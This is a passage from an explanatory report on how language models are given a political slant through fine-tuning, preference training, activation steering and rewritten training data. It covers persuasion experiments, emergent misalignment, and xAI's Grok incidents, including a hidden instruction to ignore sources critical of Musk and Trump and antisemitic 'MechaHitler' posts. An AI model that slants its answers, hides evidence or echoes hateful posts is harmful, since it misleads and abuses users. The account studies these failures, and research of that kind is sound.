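| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
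| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and Steve McIntosh's *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

Each set also included answers that GPT-3.5 had written in the intended style, and each model trained on its set twice. The left-wing and right-wing models cost about $2,000 in total, according to a press article quoted on the university course page *How Chatbots became Political*. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 800,000 times as many tokens as fine-tuning RightWingGPT. The model could already write about taxes or abortion before fine-tuning, so the new text only had to change which side it took.

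RightWingGPT moved right on the political tests, LeftWingGPT moved left, and DepolarizingGPT ended up nearer the centre. Rozado judged that DepolarizingGPT's answers were consistently moderate, rather than a mix of extreme answers from both sides that cancelled out.

Political tests resemble the question-and-answer part of the training data, so the models' free writing is a better check. Rozado later found that both partisan models showed the intended slant when recommending policies and describing politicians. But RightWingGPT only slightly favoured phrases typical of Republicans in Congress, while LeftWingGPT strongly favoured Democratic ones, perhaps because the Democratic phrases are more common in everyday English.

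The method also works with text other than magazines and on more than one company's models. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political* (2024) describes a project that made several models lean right by training them on posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and lean left by training them on political discussions from Reddit.

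Rozado meant the first model as a warning that partisan chatbots would increase polarisation. Several participants at a 2025 Hoover Institution conference accepted that risk and still preferred a market of models with different politics. The case for such a market is stronger when a chatbot states its politics openly, as GIPPR does, than when users think they are getting a neutral answer.

### Rewarding one side's answers

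Preference training requires pairs of answers, which makes the data more expensive to prepare. To build a conservative model, a developer could ask whether to raise the minimum wage and mark an answer about lost jobs as better than one about poor families' incomes. The model can still learn to give balanced answers if the rejected answer is always a progressive argument, but it learns to avoid balance too if some of the rejected answers are balanced.

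Preference training changes the parameters too, so the lean lasts until someone trains the model again. The lean may also appear on subjects the training examples didn't cover, as Dierking and colleagues found for cultural values. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on balanced answers worked better than preference training for removing an existing lean.

Developers mostly use post-training for the opposite purpose, to make answers less partisan. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B to find out what this does inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in these numbers that separates Republican text from Democratic text, and scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction:

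partisan score = activations · direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. A positive score means that the activations resemble those for Republican tweets, and a negative score those for Democratic ones. Across 84 prompts, the base model's scores spanned a range of 1.75, and the assistant's only 0.40. The base model also took sides more in its answers. Given "Medicare for All would", it continued with "be a disaster for the American people", while the assistant described the proposal neutrally. On abortion, the base model argued for the progressive side, while the assistant listed arguments on both sides.

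Tam used the assistant to find the direction, so the base model's scores are better evidence of how much its activations vary than of its politics. Meta's post-training also combined fine-tuning with preference training, and comparing the two models can't separate their effects. But the assistant could still distinguish the parties' language internally, so it had kept its knowledge of partisanship while mostly leaving it out of its answers. This may be why a few hundred examples are enough to make an assistant partisan, though Tam did not test fine-tuning.

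### Steering the activations

Researchers can also push an open-weight model's activations towards one political side while it is writing. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues tried this on the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025). They used 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts to find which attention heads (the components that combine information from different parts of a text) best distinguished the two. A simple classifier using only the best head told them apart with 90% accuracy.

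For each chosen head, they averaged its activations over the liberal texts and over the conservative ones, and took the direction from one average to the other. While the model was answering, they changed the head's output:

new output = old output + strength × usual spread × direction

The "usual spread" is how much the head's activations normally vary along that direction. Scaling the push by this amount suits it to each head. Reversing the direction pushes the model the other way. Pushing 256 heads, a quarter of the total, at a strength of 25 moved the model's Political Compass results in English towards the intended side under all 11 phrasings of the prompt.

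Directions found in English text also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but they made some of the answers unusable. When the researchers steered the model towards liberal views in Turkish, the average number of unusable answers on the 62-statement quiz rose from 0.6 to 32.8. Steering towards conservative views in Romanian raised the average from 2.9 to 25.6. In English, the average stayed below two for both liberal and conservative steering.

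Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and its effect ends when the researcher turns it off. It is therefore more useful for research than for commercial products, at least until someone shows that it works on larger models and on tasks other than quizzes.

### More pretraining on one side's text

Continued pretraining changes the model the most and usually costs the most. The developer trains a base model to predict a large amount of partisan text, then has to turn the result into an assistant. The political lean can appear in what the model presents as background fact as well as in its opinions, and it can survive the later training. Waight and colleagues' model still called China democratic after ordinary post-training in English.

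A hobbyist or a small organisation can now do continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Avertry used all three to turn one of Google's Gemma 4 models into *BibleAI*, a small model for questions about theology and church history. BibleAI is religious rather than partisan, but a political party could use the same steps.

The best-known political example is GPT-4chan. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained GPT-J, an open-weight base model with six billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from "Politically Incorrect", a 4chan message board known for racist abuse. Kilcher then let the model post thousands of messages on the same board, where many users took it for a person. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, blocked downloads after other researchers objected.

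GPT-4chan had no assistant training, so it wrote posts instead of answering questions. It reproduced the board's slurs and conspiracy theories along with its politics, because a model trained on raw text learns to copy whatever is common in it. A developer who wants conservative arguments without the abuse has to choose the training text accordingly, as Rozado did with magazines and books.

### Do slanted chatbots change people's minds?

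Fisher and colleagues recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats online and randomly assigned each to the liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They did not tell participants that the model might have a slant. Participants had to send at least three messages in each task, and sent about five on average.

In the first task, they gave their opinions on two fairly obscure topics before and after discussing them with the model. Conservatives usually support one of the topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Liberals usually support the other, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. Fisher and colleagues compared the slanted models with the neutral one by estimating:

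change in opinion = baseline + β₁ × liberal model + β₂ × conservative model

The researchers used a form of regression in which e^β is an odds ratio. Each model's term is 1 for people who used that model and 0 for everyone else, and a positive change is a move to the right. For Democrats discussing a liberal topic, β₂ was 1.44, so talking to the conservative model multiplied the odds of a larger move to the right by about 4.2. For Republicans, it multiplied those odds by about 4.1. On conservative topics, the conservative model multiplied Democrats' odds by 2.7, while the liberal model cut Republicans' odds by more than half.

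The conservative model hardly moved Republicans on conservative topics because they already supported them. On liberal topics, the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved people of both parties to the left. A chatbot can evidently change opinions on an unfamiliar subject without taking a side, perhaps just by describing it.

In the second task, each participant acted as a mayor dividing money among four services, and could revise the budget after talking to the model. Participants changed their budgets most when the model's politics were opposite to their own.

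| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |

These are average changes in each service's share of the budget. The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different subjects. For example, the conservative model wrote more about security and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a more equitable society.

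About 54% of the people who used a slanted model recognised the slant, and they seemed to be swayed about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more than average about AI were swayed less in some comparisons. The study was too small to be sure of either result, and the researchers did not assign knowledge or awareness at random.

The experiment is good evidence that a short conversation with a strongly slanted chatbot can shift opinions for at least a few minutes. It doesn't show how long the shift lasts, or that it would happen on abortion or Trump, where most people have already made up their minds. The researchers also told the models which side to take on each topic, so the milder lean of an ordinary chatbot might shift opinions less in each conversation, though it would reach far more people.

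### When the training spreads

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of the training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then gave dangerous advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the examples seems to matter more than the code itself.

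Others have reproduced the effect with different harmful material. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The cause is still disputed, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), and the measured size of the effect can change substantially when a different model grades the same answers.

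Ordinary political text, such as an article from *National Review* or *The New Yorker*, isn't harmful in itself the way insecure code or reckless financial advice is. The best test of training on such text is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of defensible answers, most of them written by Claude, and then asked it about subjects such as criminal justice, health and the environment. The economics answers were in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. Another set was copied word for word from think tank websites, including those of the Heritage Foundation on the right and the Center for American Progress on the left.

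| Training text | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.19 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.17 to the left |
| Market-oriented business advice | 62 | 0.14 to the right |
| Workplace advice centred on diversity | 50 | 0.15 to the left |
| Right-leaning think tanks | 147 | 0.07 to the right |
| Left-leaning think tanks | 92 | 0.11 to the left |

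The scale runs from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and another copy of GPT-4.1 assigned the scores. Models from Anthropic and Google and an older OpenAI model regraded the main sets of answers and produced nearly the same pattern. The economics models also changed their answers to questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The right-leaning model chose options such as "right" and "clockwise" 54% of the time, the original model 47%, and the left-leaning model 42%.

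Some answers became extreme after training. A model trained on left-leaning economics produced an argument that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. A conversational version of the right-leaning model produced the claim that genes explain most of the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white people, which the evidence does not establish. The researchers measured how often answers were extreme using 170 provocative prompts, half about far-right ideas and half about far-left ones. The original model gave highly extreme answers 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 24.7% after training on material from the right-leaning think tanks and to 5.1% after training on material from the left-leaning ones.

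The right-leaning think-tank text moved the average score from 0.58 to 0.51, almost exactly the centre, but the model now gave an extreme answer to about one provocative prompt in four. A developer trying to correct a left lean would miss this if they checked only the average, and would conclude that the correction had worked.

The gap between 24.7% and 5.1% doesn't show that conservative text is more dangerous. The two think-tank sets differed in size and subject, the researchers trained only one model on each, and the extremity ratings came from GPT-4.1, which may itself lean left. In the better-matched economics sets, the average extremity score across all prompts rose from 0.10 to 0.30 for the right-leaning model and to 0.27 for the left-leaning one.

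Ideology isn't the whole explanation either. The right-leaning economics model scored slightly higher on far-left prompts than on far-right ones, and a model trained on deliberately balanced economics answers reached 0.25. Part of the change may occur because fine-tuning of any kind weakens a model's safety training. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly found that training on tasks that weren't necessarily harmful often made models riskier, though two became safer on average on copyright.

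Training on ordinary partisan text can therefore spread a political lean to other subjects and make extreme answers more common. There is less evidence that it causes the general misconduct that Betley and colleagues found. When users described dangerous delusions, such as treating diabetes without insulin, the two models trained on academic economics challenged them slightly more than the original model did, while the one trained on market-oriented business advice challenged them less.

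How far training spreads to a model's other political views also depends on the material. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an attempt to make one Qwen model liberal by training it to support teams from coastal states, and another conservative by training it to support teams from the South. Neither model moved clearly left or right on nine political questions, though both occasionally gave radical answers. Support for a southern team may be too weak a sign of political views for a model to learn a whole ideology from it.

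Graham and colleagues tried to reduce these shifts by mixing an equal number of everyday assistant examples into the training data. This removed about half of the left-leaning economics model's shift, and left the right-leaning one with a significant shift on only two of ten subjects. As a quick check before training, they also suggest putting five of the training examples in the system prompt and seeing how the model's answers change on other subjects. In their tests, this usually showed the direction of the change that training would cause but greatly understated its size, and it missed some changes altogether.

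## What happened when xAI tried to make Grok less woke?

xAI released Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots that Musk considered left-leaning. Musk and many of his supporters soon found Grok too woke as well, and the company set about correcting it. It gave its human trainers political guidance, repeatedly changed the system prompt, and planned to rewrite the text on which it would train later versions.

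The guidance became public in February 2025, after Business Insider reviewed internal documents and interviewed seven current and former employees. Its report, reprinted by BusinessGhana as *Inside Grok's war on woke*, describes how xAI told its "tutors", or data annotators, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The sample prompts included questions about whether it is possible to be racist against white people, and whether it is OK to misgender Caitlyn Jenner to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A later Grok may handle the Jenner question well only because tutors had covered it, so a good answer is poor evidence of Grok's judgement on other moral questions.

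According to CBS News, xAI also told tutors that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", and shouldn't claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. Both rules are reasonable, and the second is sound for settled facts. But tutors looking for left-wing faults will find more of them than right-wing faults, unless they also have a list of right-wing faults to look for. Outsiders can't tell how much the guidance changed Grok, because they have no version trained without it for comparison.

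### Two instructions that xAI disowned

Later that month, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its "thought process". The output included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to PolitiFact's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Babuschkin, the xAI engineer, wrote that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without understanding xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI withdrew the instruction. When Fortune (2025) asked Grok the same question, it answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation" but wasn't running a grand scheme.

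This instruction had little to do with wokeness or political balance, since it hid evidence about two particular people. Users could discover it because xAI did not try to keep its system prompts secret, a policy Babuschkin defended at the time. Removing the instruction restored direct answers only briefly. From April, Grok 2 and Grok 3 avoided the question and presented misinformation as a matter of opinion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*.

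In mid-May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok's reply didn't mention baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated", cited high murder rates on farms, and added that South African courts had described the narrative as "imagined". The claim is false, since there is no evidence of a state-sponsored or organised campaign to kill white farmers. Grok had been made to raise the subject, but this reply didn't fully endorse the claim.

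xAI announced on 15 May that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It did not satisfy everyone. Musk was promoting the genocide claim himself at the time, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that people had long wondered whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with Grok's answers for political reasons. The coincidence is suspicious, but it doesn't identify who made the change.

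Even if xAI's accounts of both incidents are accurate, one employee could change the political answers Grok gave everyone on X by adding a sentence or two to its system prompt. Fine-tuning a model requires assembling examples and running the training, which gives colleagues more chances to notice the change.

### From "legacy media" to MechaHitler

In June, a user complained that Grok was too progressive because it had written that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that statement, but Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. After another answer drew on Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group that Musk was suing, he told the chatbot, "Your sourcing is terrible", and promised an update that week, according to Musk Watch.

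Musk's complaint about sources is stronger than his complaint about the violence. A chatbot that treats an activist group as a neutral source will adopt the group's choice of subjects and wording, so developers have good reason to correct this. Telling the chatbot to distrust the press in general is a cruder fix, because it doesn't help the chatbot identify which reports are wrong.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Users soon noticed a change. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok, citing the Heritage Foundation, had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and that an outside expert attributed the change to the new instructions.

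On 8 July, an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, apparently a troll, called children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok replied that people with such surnames, an allusion to Jews, kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with this, Grok named Adolf Hitler, and in another reply it described rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler". According to Maginative, Grok also made offensive comments about Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of its content after it insulted President Erdogan. xAI stopped Grok's replies on the evening of 8 July.

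### What caused the posts of 8 July?

xAI gave its explanation on Friday of the same week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds the Grok account on X had brought back a set of old instructions. xAI blamed three of them:

- Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
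- it should understand a post's tone, context and language, and "reflect that in your response"
- it should reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging

xAI had found the instructions responsible by ablation, removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour went away. It concluded that these lines made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. Musk had given a similar explanation on 9 July, when he wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

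The timing fits. xAI said that the update was live for 16 hours, which would take it to 3 p.m. Pacific time (6 p.m. Eastern). Czopek reports that at about that time Grok was describing its earlier posts as "an unacceptable error". The instruction to be politically incorrect had been in place for days before the worst posts, so it was probably not enough to cause them alone. The instruction to match a post's tone explains why Grok responded to a vicious post in kind, and in this respect it made Grok behave more like a base model. It is a weaker explanation for the Nazi references that, according to Engadget, sometimes appeared unprompted.

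Outside experts gave more weight to Grok's training. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, which contain a lot of misinformation and conspiracy theories. He also warned that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how a chatbot responds, which is compatible with xAI's account.

xAI went too far when it described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that appears in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). A system prompt can only draw out what a model is already able to write, and safety training determines how easily it does so. Ablation can show that Grok needed those three lines to produce the posts. It can't show that another model would have produced them with the same lines. To test that, xAI would have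 had to run the old instructions on several models, and its statement reports no such test.

Nobody outside the company could check the ablation either. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Willison pointed out that the line about offending politically correct people had never appeared in the prompts xAI had published since May. That is consistent with the claim that old code had added it by accident, but it also means the published prompts were an incomplete record of what Grok received. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, noted that the revealed commands also included an instruction to be "maximally based", which xAI did not list among the main causes.

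Most likely, the old instructions triggered the posts, and Grok's training and the hateful threads supplied their content. xAI seems to have been unsure about the separate instruction that allowed Grok to be politically incorrect. It removed that instruction from Grok 3 after the posts, but The Decoder found a similar one in Grok 4's system prompt, this time limited to well-supported statements.

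### Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, a day after the posts, and users soon found a new problem. Asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched for what Musk had written about it. xAI confirmed this in a statement quoted by Willison. Grok had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was made by xAI, and so it looked for the views of the company or its owner. The same statement described how Grok, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme.

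Willison thought that most likely nobody had instructed Grok to consult Musk. Grok searched for Musk's views when asked whom "you" support, but when asked whom "one" should support, it used a wider range of sources and gave a table of arguments. A political lean can therefore enter through a web search that no one at the company planned, though this seems unlikely at a company whose owner posts less about politics.

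xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For questions about Grok's own identity or preferences, it told the model not to trust what other people had written online. These changes reduced Musk's influence on Grok, at least as far as instructions could.

### What the instructions changed

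The New York Times tested how these instructions affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters sent Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, through the developer interface with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, and examined thousands of answers. If the underlying model stayed the same, any consistent change between dates had to come from the instructions.

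Some of the changes were abrupt. The first and last rows below come from The Decoder, and the second from WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Can't say "without neutral statistics" (May) | The left, by number of incidents (July) |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |
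| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (8 July) | Two (11 July) |

Grok gave the fertility answer after Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and it matches his concern about birth rates. The question asks for a judgement, and neither answer is neutral. An even-handed chatbot would describe what different people fear and why. The question about violence is factual once someone specifies what to count. Grok's June statement was about how deadly the attacks were, and its July answer was about how many there were, so the July answer didn't refute the June one.

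By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also reports movement in both directions.

That means the answers to at least 21 of the 41 questions moved right and about 14 moved left. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split of 21 to 14 or wider would occur about three times in ten, so the count alone is weak evidence of an overall move to the right. The pattern by subject is better evidence of a systematic change, though not the one Musk had asked for. Instructions to distrust the media and risk giving offence don't mention abortion, and a model could apply "politically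 incorrect" to either side's orthodoxies.

The Times also tested a version sold to businesses without these political instructions, and its answers were more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices. That explains the difference between the two versions, but similarity to ChatGPT is weak evidence of neutrality, since most tests put ChatGPT left of centre. The result suggests that xAI's training up to mid-2025 had produced a model much like its competitors, and that most of what users saw as anti-woke came from a few sentences placed before their questions.

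xAI could also reverse those changes in days. On 11 July it told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July it went back to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. The Times's comparison can only cover instructions that its reporters knew about, which excludes any that reached Grok through unpublished code.

### Rewriting "the entire corpus of human knowledge"

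In June 2025 Musk announced a more lasting correction. xAI would use Grok 3.5, which it might call Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" by removing errors and adding "missing information", then retrain Grok on the result. He said models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". After the July incident, he wrote that the internet contains a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and much less from the right, which "doesn't write very much".

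This is partly correct. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the open collections that Ceron and colleagues examined, though only by about two to one. Developers already filter their training data and use language models to write some of it. According to TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, Musk said on the All-In podcast that Grok would take a page from Wikipedia, a book or a website, decide what was true, partly true, false or missing, and write a corrected version. If Grok checked claims against budgets, court records and original studies, it could find errors that thousands of articles had copied from one another.

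Whether the corpus would improve depends on how often Grok damages true statements as well as how often it repairs false ones:

false share afterwards = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × s

Here e is the share of statements that were false to begin with, d is the share of those that Grok corrects, and s is the share of true statements that it makes false. Suppose that 50 statements in every 1,000 are false and Grok corrects 40 of them. If it makes 1% of the true statements false, about 20 false statements remain. If it makes 5% of them false, about 58 remain, more than at the start. In this example, rewriting increases the number of false statements if s is above about 4%. The formula doesn't count mistakes in the "missing information" that Grok adds.

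Errors from a single rewriter are also harder to detect. When different people make different mistakes, their disagreement appears in the training data. If Grok is wrong about immigration, it can put the same mistake into every page on the subject and remove the evidence against it. Grok also learned what counts as an error from the corpus that Musk distrusts, so without other instructions it might keep most of that corpus's lean. If it were told to distrust the media, it would write the lean of those instructions into the new text, and the next model would learn it as fact. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state news suggests that ordinary post-training might not remove that lean.

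Musk asked for "divisive facts" that were true to use in training Grok. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that Covid-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. Czopek identifies all three as false. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* also found Holocaust denial among the suggestions. xAI could have discarded the false claims, but CBS News reported that nobody outside the company knew whether it used the submissions or how it checked them.

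There seems to be no public evidence that xAI has trained a released Grok on a rewritten corpus. Grok 4 came out less than three weeks after the announcement, and Musk had planned for it to rewrite the corpus, not to be trained on the result. xAI may have used rewritten text in later versions, since it was still describing the method months afterwards. When Grok 4 came out, The Decoder noted that xAI had not published a system card, the document in which developers usually describe how they trained and tested a model.

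Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk had fired from Twitter, told Axios that changing the data would be expensive but that she wouldn't put it past xAI to try. She also said that other companies were having the same conversations about steering their models, and that Musk was just saying it publicly. Announcing the attempt at least gives users a reason to check the result, which they may not have when a company changes its data without saying so.

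### Grokipedia as a test of the method

Grokipedia is the closest thing to a public sample of such rewriting. It opened with about 885,000 articles. Fortune (2025) described Grok sorting the contents of a source, such as a Wikipedia page, into true, partly true, false and missing, which is the same procedure Musk had set out for training data. Articles adapted from Wikipedia carry a notice acknowledging it. However, xAI's use of one method for both the encyclopedia and training data doesn't show that Grok learned from Grokipedia.

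Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that more than half of Grokipedia's entries largely follow Wikipedia, often word for word. The heavily rewritten entries tend to cover sensitive subjects, and Grok added many less reputable sources to them. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles for political neutrality. They report that earlier comparisons found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, though Grokipedia was modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia.

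The most detailed evidence concerns politicians. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used a program that estimates, for each sentence, the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. They averaged these over a biography and calculated:

lean = probability of supporting conservatives − probability of supporting liberals

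shift = lean on Grokipedia − lean on Wikipedia

In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republicans had a biography that was further right on Grokipedia, by 0.126 on average. The biographies of 590 Democrats shifted by only 0.001 on average, with about half moving in each direction. The average shift for all 98,013 biographies, across all countries and professions, was 0.002. The political change is concentrated in a small group of articles, so someone who checked a random sample of Grokipedia's biographies would find almost none.

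Party turned out to be a rough stand-in for ideology. For 1,022 politicians, Koch and Posztos had a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. In November the shift followed a line:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology score

Grokipedia's article on a conservative with a score of +0.5 is about 0.18 to the right of Wikipedia's. For a Democrat at −0.3 there is almost no shift, and for one at −0.6 the shift is about 0.07 to the left. Koch and Posztos describe this as stretching the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, and suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. But there is also some overall movement to the right, since Grokipedia is still 0.067 to the right of Wikipedia at a score of zero.

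The program can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law banning abortion after a heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia begins its sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the program's estimate of the probability that the author is conservative rises from nearly zero to nearly one. The phrase uses the movement's own name for itself, but it also plainly describes DeWine's position. Such a large change from one phrase suggests that the program is a crude measure of single sentences, though its averages over whole biographies are more dependable. The pattern also held among the pairs of articles closest in length, so it isn't just because Grokipedia includes more about everyone's politics.

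Musk's personal loyalties seem to have had little effect. Republicans in races where his political committee, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 had an average shift of 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money. The groups contained only 27 and 31 people, so a small bonus for the candidates he backed is still possible.

None of this shows which encyclopedia is more accurate, since Wikipedia is the point of comparison and not a neutral standard. The way Grokipedia corrects mistakes gives more cause for doubt. Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, but Grokipedia's readers can only suggest changes for Grok to approve. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions. In August, DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (2026)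 reported that suggestions were going unreviewed. They found that none of Grokipedia's six million articles had changed since 24 April, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March, so its mistakes can also reach people who don't read it.

### Is Grok balanced now?

In June 2026 Musk claimed that Grok was balanced. Schorr (2026) reported in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* that the Post's test that month put every chatbot it examined, including Grok, left of centre. The Post supplied its own system prompt, so the result mainly reflects what Grok had learned in training. Three years of trying to build an anti-woke model had apparently not removed the model's lean, even if the test's 30-word limit on answers exaggerated it.

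Web sources can shift Grok's political recommendations in either direction. In October 2026 it recommended mostly Republicans when it could search and mostly declined to choose when it couldn't. Miyazaki and Hall found a different effect in Japan, where they gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI invented voter profiles and asked which party to vote for. Stanford FSI reported that a model's recommendations leaned further left when it could search X. The researchers had expected the opposite, based on American political discussion on the site. A developer who relies on X to counter a left-wing press could therefore move a model further left in another country.

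Musk's claim has some support. The evaluation company Vetto tested neutrality in conversations of 26 to 30 messages. Another model played the user, and a panel of four models judged the answers. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 57% and GPT-5.5 at 34%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of the five models listed, at 30%, although it had been by far the most balanced in the Post's test.

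Unlike the other test, Vetto's measured whether a model stays neutral when a user keeps pressing it. Gemini may present both sides at first and then give way, while Grok may lean left in its first answer but yield less to pressure. Vetto acknowledges that its judges may have political biases. On present evidence, Grok is more balanced than its rivals in one kind of long conversation, but not in short answers or when it has to name a candidate after searching the web.

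## What should go into a deliberately unfiltered base model?

xAI changed Grok's politics mainly by giving new instructions to a finished assistant. The makers of a base model have no assistant to instruct, so they can influence its politics only through the text they choose and the point at which they stop training.

Developers who call a base model "unfiltered" also have to explain what they mean. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI trained its model *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* on web text that a program had already selected for quality. About 17% of the model's mid-training text came from Flan, a collection of instructions and answers. "Unfiltered" in its name means only that EleutherAI left out the biology filter it was testing.

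### Choosing the sources

Most pretraining collections rely heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. No crawl is a neutral sample of opinion, because crawls collect only what people publish openly on the web. They miss most subscription newspapers, most recent books and nearly everything people say aloud. American talk radio, for example, is mostly conservative, and a crawl includes it only if someone posts a transcript. Model makers must either accept these gaps or add other sources and decide how much of each to include.

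In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. In one experiment, they measured what different sources contribute by removing one category of text at a time from The Pile and testing the resulting models on 27 sets of questions. Scores fell by 4.8% on average without the Common Crawl pages and by 2.7% without books. Removing social text, about 1% of the collection, made almost no difference.

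Online discussions may be more useful for breadth of opinion than their effect on these test scores suggests. Most of the test questions have right answers, so the scores don't measure whether a model can still argue like a farmer or a union organiser. Makers who relied on the scores alone might therefore leave discussions out.

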